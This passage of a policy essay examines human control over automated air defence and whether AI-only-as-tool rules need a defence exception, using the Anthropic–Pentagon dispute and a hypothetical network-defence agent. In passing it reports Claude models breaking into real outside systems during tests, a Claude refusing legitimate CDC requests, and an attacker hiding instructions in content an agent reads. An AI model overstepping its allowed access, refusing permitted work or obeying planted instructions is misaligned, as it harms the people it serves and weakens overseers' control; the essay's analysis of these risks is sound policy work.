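Bode and Watts begin by describing how armed forces handed more and more tasks to air defence computers, while operators went from actively controlling engagements to passively supervising them. In their account, speed, complexity and the demands of the job then left operators unable to deliberate about particular targets. When accidents happened, armed forces changed some procedures but did not reconsider whether so much automation was desirable. Bode and Watts combine this history with a claim from the study of international relations that what states do repeatedly can become a norm, a shared idea of appropriate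 behaviour, even if nobody writes it down. They conclude that states have tacitly accepted a reduced role for people, and that this undercuts the attempt in Geneva to make meaningful human control a legal duty.

The title of the study *Meaning-less Human Control* refers to two claims. The first is that control is meaningless in some engagements because the operator cannot exercise it. The second is that control has come to mean less over time, as each step of automation reduced it a little further.

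They support their claim about history with a catalogue of the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They also studied four types of system involved in disasters: the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the missile launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Iranian battery that hit Flight 752, and Patriot. These cases support their claim that operators can be given minimal but impossibly difficult jobs.

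The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread, but weaker evidence about how crews behave, because the US Army and Navy used similar modes very differently. The four case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often operators lack real control.

The cases also include serious human errors that automation did not cause. The captain of USS *Vincennes* might have held fire if he had relied on his computer alone, and the Iranian operator fired without permission. Little is publicly known about how the crew in Ukraine identified their target. Bode and Watts could reply that they are criticising how people and machines work together, and that people are likely to fail when a display is confusing or they have nothing to do until the last minute. That is a fair description of Patriot in 2003. But the broader the claim becomes, the harder it is to think of an accident with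 automated equipment that would count against it.

A different objection is that governments have good reasons to accept automatic air defence. A missile has nobody aboard, few harmless objects behave like one, and people may die if the system does not fire. Governments can hold this view and still want strict rules for other weapons, as Germany, Greece, Spain and Sweden evidently do. All four operate Patriot, and all four joined the statement in August that called the UN draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

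The objection is strongest for sea-skimming missiles. It does not explain why armed forces continued to accept automatic modes that could fire on friendly aircraft after tests had revealed misclassifications. Bode and Watts explain this more convincingly, because the Army seems to have gradually come to trust Patriot without deciding that the risk was worth it.

The claim about a wider norm needs further evidence that officials use air defence to justify less control over some other weapon. Kathleen Hicks's remark that the Pentagon has long worked with such weapons is at most a hint of this, because citing experience does not amount to lowering a standard. The US exemption has also been in writing since 2012, so the American practice was not entirely unspoken, though other governments did not help draft the exemption.

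Bode and Watts recommend that states describe openly how they operate automatic air defences. They also want a treaty to apply their three conditions for meaningful human control to specific targeting decisions, and warn that training alone cannot guarantee such control. Applied literally, the condition that operators can question the machine's choice would rule out automatic fire against the fastest missiles. Negotiators would have to give up that defence, weaken the condition until it meant little, or write an exception.

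### A strict default with listed exceptions

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, an Italian scholar of international law, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single level of human control for all weapons. They propose the strictest levels as a default and allow weaker ones only as exceptions, for uses that states have listed in an international agreement.

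They build on a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack.
2. The software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. The software selects a target and attacks without a person.

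The default level of human control is one or two. A state that wants less control has to persuade others that people could still stop an unlawful attack, that someone would be answerable for what happens, and that decisions affecting people's lives would remain with moral agents, which machines are not. The required level depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the strict default by pointing to uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave.

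The case for letting Phalanx operate at level four would be strong on the open ocean. Its rules are fixed, its range is short, and an incoming missile has nobody aboard for a machine to decide to kill. The captain who switches the gun on can be held responsible for the result. However, a sailor often cannot veto a shot in time to stop an unlawful attack. States could make up for this by requiring an empty stretch of sea, a time limit and a captain's order. The case for level four would not hold near a harbour or against small boats. Even the gun's manual mode would be only level three, because the program chooses the target and a sailor approves it.

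Under the default, a Patriot battery would need an exception even when its crew approve every launch. Its semi-automatic mode, which many in the debate treat as proper human control, is also level three. States might grant an exception for use against aircraft on condition that crews check speed and flight history. They might allow level four against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. A request for level four over Iraq in 2003 should have failed. For any exception covering "ballistic missiles", states would also have to specify who decides that a track is one.

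The practical obstacle to this proposal is getting states to agree. A navy would have to apply the strict default to its automatic guns until states approved an exception, and few navies would accept that while under attack. Negotiators could reduce the problem by adopting the default and a first list of exceptions together, with a date for reviewing each entry. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state could block the list, and in November states could not agree on the word "negotiate".

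## What the exception suggests for rules that allow only AI tools

Rules for artificial intelligence in general could also set a strict default and list exceptions. Several proposals would permit AI systems that serve as tools under human direction and forbid general AI that acts autonomously. Under these rules, someone would soon ask to let a system act alone on the ground that people are too slow, the same argument used for automatic air and missile defence.

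### What the proposals count as a tool

The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letter on offensive autonomous weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong *autonomy* if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong *generality* if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It has strong *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

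Developers could build systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the risk rises. A system with all three would need official approval before training and a guarantee before release that the risk of major harm stays within authorised limits. Aguirre would also forbid any model that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second when running, until countries agree to lift the cap.

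Most of what remains can count as "Tool AI", provided that people can control it. Aguirre takes control to mean that people stay closely involved and keep the key decisions, and that any part that acts alone has a guaranteed limit on what it can do. The guarantee must include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

Others would restrict AI differently. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but not act in it. The same year Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code without fixed limits. Their examples include a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the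 error by comparing warning systems.

US Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 2026 would apply a tool-only rule to weapons alone. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation.

### Whether Phalanx would pass

These proposals were written with modern AI in mind, so the verdicts on a ship's gun below are inferences from their definitions.

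| Test for a forbidden system or a permitted tool | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Does the system learn from data? (Aguirre's definition of AI) | No; the rules would not cover it |
| Is it autonomous, general and intelligent all at once? (Aguirre) | No; it does one job |
| Do people make the key decisions? (Aguirre's first element of control) | Doubtful; the gun decides when to fire |
| Does it only explain and answer? (Scientist AI) | No; it acts |
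| Can it write and run its own code without fixed limits? (Mitchell and colleagues) | No; its program is fixed |

If a navy replaced Phalanx's fixed rules with a trained network, the gun would count as an autonomous system with a narrow task under Aguirre's regime, as self-driving cars do. Existing safety law would still apply to those cars, but the strict liability he wants for systems with all three properties would not.

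Phalanx might also count as intelligent because it aims faster than any person can, though it is debatable whether aiming is the kind of task the term is meant to cover. If so, it would have two strong properties and would need registration with a national authority, a written case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and independent audits. Rules that allow only AI tools could therefore permit Phalanx without an exemption and still subject it to more outside checking than the Pentagon does.

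Phalanx does worse on control. Firing is surely a key decision, and in automatic mode no person makes it. Aguirre lists life-and-death decisions among the things people may inappropriately automate. A navy also could not easily provide his guarantee, because it would first need to know how often its automatic modes select the wrong target.

Whether a rule needs an exception for defence therefore depends on what it forbids. A ban on general systems that act autonomously allows the gun without an exception, but a rule that a person must make every important decision forbids it unless the drafters add one.

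### Conditions or a blanket exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore covers neither a trained network that aims a gun at incoming missiles nor one that picks out people to kill from drone video. Aguirre counts the military exclusion among the Act's weaknesses.

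EU lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act because national security is the responsibility of the member states and, according to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for military AI. The exclusion is also easy to apply, because nobody has to decide how little warning makes an attack time-critical. But it has no conditions, whereas the Pentagon's exemption waives only the senior review and covers only the intended use.

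A blanket exclusion for defence would weaken a tool-only regime more than it weakens the AI Act. The Act mostly regulates uses, which change when a product moves from a hospital to an army. A tool-only regime regulates what a system can do, and a general model can do the same things in a defence ministry as in an office. This is an inference, but it follows closely from Aguirre's view that the danger lies in the combination of properties. His list of grounds for lighter liability (low computing power, weakness, narrowness, passivity, or guaranteed safety) does not include defence.

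### Missile defence in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government argued over an exception of this kind, with no statute to settle it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

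Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if missiles were on their way to the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the company's contract terms would have let its models support missile defence and similar uses. Sources close to the company described the offer as an exception to the ban.

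Michael repeated his version in a declaration to the California court. He said the exchange took place at a meeting on 4 December 2025 and described a call "in real time" to seek an exception. Other accounts differ in the details. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official describes one intercontinental missile, while Albergotti's sources spoke of several hypersonic ones. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

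Michael gave a different account on a podcast in March. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him describing two scenarios, a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm, and the company offering an exception for each. He refused these exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. An exception agreed in advance would need no phone call, so both accounts can be true only if Anthropic changed its position during the three months of talks.

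Michael's scenarios resemble the defensive exception. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a missile in space, where there is little else to hit. In another, a laser shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. The laser has a materiel target and a local area to defend, though he did not mention a supervisor. Yet The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes an email in which he told Amodei that "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The Pentagon's own directive draws such a distinction. Michael probably objected less to the distinction than to letting a supplier draw it.

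Anthropic's reasons were mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and an objection based on reliability weakens as models improve. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, so missile defence with a human supervisor may never have fallen under the ban or needed an exception.

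The courts have since ruled on the government's punishment of Anthropic, but not on the weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August the California court held that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, but noted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it performing national security functions. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic had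 conceded that the Pentagon could choose its contractors.

Neither ruling determines whether a general model may select and engage targets, or what conditions a missile defence exception should contain. The published accounts do not give the wording that Anthropic offered, so it is unclear whether that wording required a supervisor or a defined area. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael, which leaves the limits mainly to the law and to a directive that the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under this directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is not true of Phalanx in automatic mode.

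### Copying the exception to network defence

Suppose that an electricity company has 4,000 computers and wants an AI agent to defend them against automated attacks. The agent runs on a general model. It can isolate computers, block outside addresses, disable accounts and change settings. A tool-only rule requires a person to approve each of these actions, and the company asks for an exemption because its engineers are too slow. Its argument by analogy with air defence has five premises:

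1. The function is narrow and testable.
2. People are too slow to approve each action.
3. The targets and the area are bounded.
4. Someone can stop the system.
5. The exception stays confined to this function.

If all five hold, the company concludes, the agent should be free to act without approval, as Phalanx is.

Phalanx has a narrow function that is easier to test than an AI agent's. It bases its decision on a few measurements, such as distance, speed and course. If there were four and testers divided each into 100 steps, a simulator could run all 100 million combinations. The agent reads log files, emails and web pages. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, so testers can try only a sample. An enemy can deceive Phalanx's radar but cannot give the gun a new task, whereas an attacker writes some of what the agent reads and can hide an instruction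 in it, such as to leave one computer alone.

Aguirre describes the same difference in general terms. Narrow AI may produce surprising results, but its scope and behaviour are predictable, while a general system can be unpredictable in all three. The parties in the California case did not dispute that models like Claude can depart from their makers' goals, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. These models can also fail by refusing requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was not using the version made for government. A defensive system that misclassified its task as hacking and refused to do it would be no use in an attack.

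Phalanx does not fully meet this premise either, as the gun that locked on to chaff in 1991 showed, but the agent falls much further short. The company could avoid much of the problem by letting a small fixed program isolate any computer that meets set criteria, while the general model only advises the engineers. Aguirre favours composite systems of this kind, whose parts people can monitor and understand.

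**People are too slow.** Suppose, as a simplification, that each infected computer infects another every 30 seconds, so the number doubles each time.

| Time until someone isolates the infected computers | Computers infected by then |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 |
| 1 minute | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 1,024 |
| 6 minutes | about 4,000, the whole network |

If an engineer takes five minutes to respond, the company loses a quarter of its network, so it has a real case for automatic isolation. An engineer already at the console who responds within a minute would limit the loss to four computers, so the case depends partly on staffing. The company could also divide its network into sections that cannot reach each other, much as a navy can keep its ships away from a hostile coast.

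The need for speed also justifies only one of the agent's powers, which is isolating a computer to stop an infection from spreading. Deleting files, changing everyone's passwords or rebuilding a server can usually wait for a person. Many intruders move slowly, sometimes staying in a network for weeks before they do any harm, so the agent does not need to act faster than a person to stop them.

**Bounded targets and area.** An agent that touches only the company's own computers is defending a local area. One that breaks into the attacker's server to delete stolen data resembles a weapon that destroys a distant launcher, and the attacker may well have hijacked that server from an innocent third party. Telling the agent to stay inside the company's network is a weak limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models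 broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These were tests of attack, but a defensive agent could make the same mistake. The company would do better to configure its network to block the agent's access to anything not on an approved list.

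The agent can harm people even though all its targets are equipment. If it isolates the computer that controls a substation, a hospital may lose power.

**Someone can stop it.** The agent's actions can be easier to reverse than those of Phalanx, because an engineer can reconnect a computer ten minutes later but nobody can call back a shell. Stopping the agent in time is harder than undoing what it did, for the same reasons as in air defence. The stop control also has to work when the network is under attack, and an agent that can change settings must not be able to reach it. The model's maker cannot be relied on to stop the agent. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

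The evidence that the Pentagon's exemption has spread is mixed, but a general agent is much easier to repurpose than a gun. A Phalanx can't be switched to unrelated work such as reading the crew's email. The electricity company could give its agent a new job with one sentence, and could describe almost any job as security. The agent might start by dealing with infected computers, then move on to unusual logins, and eventually judge which employees are likely to leak documents, all with the same software and under the same exemption.

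On these facts, the company deserves an exemption for automatically isolating its less critical computers pending an engineer's review, but it has a poor case for exempting the agent as a whole.

### Criteria that an inspector can check

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how to write an exception that is hard to stretch. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) leaves out any munition that has *all* of these features:

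- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector can check this list by counting, weighing and dismantling a munition, and a weapon that meets only four of the criteria is still illegal. But the same article also excludes, in Article 2(2)(a), any munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role", with no further conditions, so air defence got easier treatment here too.

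For the electricity company, a cumulative list might read as follows. It is an invented example.

1. The system can reach only the computers on an approved list, and the network blocks it from everything else.
2. It can do nothing except isolate a computer, and an engineer can undo this within minutes.
3. The list leaves out any computer whose isolation could endanger people.
4. A named engineer is on duty and has a stop control that the system cannot reach.
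5. The system records every action in a log that it cannot alter.
6. The permission ends after a year, or earlier if the company changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use.

Phalanx would fail the second criterion because the damage its shells do cannot be undone. A rule for ships would instead need limits on place and air traffic. Drafters should therefore write a separate list for each function and avoid a general clause for "time-critical defence".

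Checkable criteria restrict the damage a mistake can do, but a system could meet all six and still isolate the wrong computers every day. Only exercises with known false alarms would reveal that. Software can also change overnight after an inspection, unlike a munition's weight. And precise drafting does not guarantee that states will join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the cluster munitions treaty.

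Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Schiff's HALO Act would require records for review after engagements, according to MeriTalk. Such records would have helped in 2003, when Patriot's data recorders near Karbala were reportedly not working. For a general model, the log should contain the inputs, the software version and the actions, because the model's own explanation of its choice may not match the real cause.

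Someone outside the organisation also has to read the logs. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or the risk score that the government version of the model recorded for each request. The safeguard that produced the scores could not intervene. A rule that relied on the supplier to notice misuse would not have worked there. The reports should include near misses, such as an engineer stopping the system just before it isolated a computer, because serious accidents may be too rare to learn from.

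**Expiry and renewal.** The Pentagon's exemption has no end date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after its adoption. An expiry date makes the user justify the permission again, and a change of system should do the same. The HALO Act would require updated reviews when a weapon's AI capabilities change significantly. For models like Claude, a change of model is easy to identify, because a deployed model stays the same until its maker replaces it with a newly trained one. Changes to its instructions and tools are harder to notice, which is why the sixth criterion covers them. Renewal can become a formality. The rule would also need a short automatic extension so that a permission does not lapse in the middle of an attack.

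If a rule exempts time-critical attacks, someone has to decide which attacks qualify. The organisation that wants the exemption and a supplier worried about its reputation both have an interest in that decision. The dispute over missile defence became so bitter partly because no rule had settled who would decide. A regulator could decide in advance which kinds of attack qualify, after timing trained people in realistic drills. During an attack, the system would compare the time left with the time those people needed, and an outside reviewer would later check whether the system had been right.

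A false alarm would also make it seem that there was no time to wait for a person, as it can in air defence. To limit the damage, the program could be required to wait for a person after a set number of isolations, such as 20 in an hour. This cap would also make it easier for a large real attack to get through, so exercises would be needed to set the number.

The claim of urgency may also come from another machine. Just Security notes that "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside commanders, does not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. If one system classified an attack as time-critical and a second acted on that classification, a person might supervise the second system, but no person would have judged whether there was an emergency.

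### Would defence swallow the rule?

Supporters of a strict tool-only regime have good reasons to refuse any exception for defence. Almost every powerful system can defend something, whether a network, a border or a currency. Aguirre also argues that states are among the main drivers of the race to general autonomous AI, because each fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. A rule that exempted defence would exempt some of the most determined builders. He would also limit how fast AI systems run, so exempting a machine because it is fast would work against his purpose.

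The Pentagon's exemption concerns how it may develop and use a particular kind of weapon, and a mistake with one gun has limited consequences. By contrast, an exception for general autonomous AI would have to let someone build what the regime exists to prevent. Aguirre expects any AI capability, once developed, to spread eventually because it is useful software, and conditions on how a model may be used would not restrain a thief who copied it.

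The reply is that no state would accept a rule that left it unable to defend itself in time. This has plenty of support. Czechia asked the UN talks to leave out defensive systems, the House bill exempts American missile defence by name, and the EU excluded military AI from its AI Act entirely. Even Anthropic, which risked its government business over autonomous weapons, says it was always willing to allow missile defence.

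But all of that evidence concerns defence in general or missile defence, and most missile defence is a narrow task. A tool-only regime like Aguirre's would already permit narrow automatic interceptors, subject to registration and audits, so states would not need a further exception to keep them. Aguirre argues that nobody can control general systems well enough to gain from them, so a state would give up little security by agreeing not to build one. He mentions cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which militaries could probably create but have chosen not to.

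That answer is least convincing for computer networks. An anti-ship missile cannot rewrite its own plan in flight to exploit a weakness it has just found in Phalanx. An attacking AI agent might do the equivalent, and could repeatedly defeat a fixed program that isolates computers by set criteria. If narrow defences fail, governments will demand general agents to defend their networks, and a rule that allows only AI tools will probably not last without an exception for those agents. If narrow tools are enough, with people handling the slower decisions, governments will want an exception more for convenience than out of necessity. Realistic exercises could test this before any state signs a treaty, with general agents attacking networks defended only by narrow tools and people.
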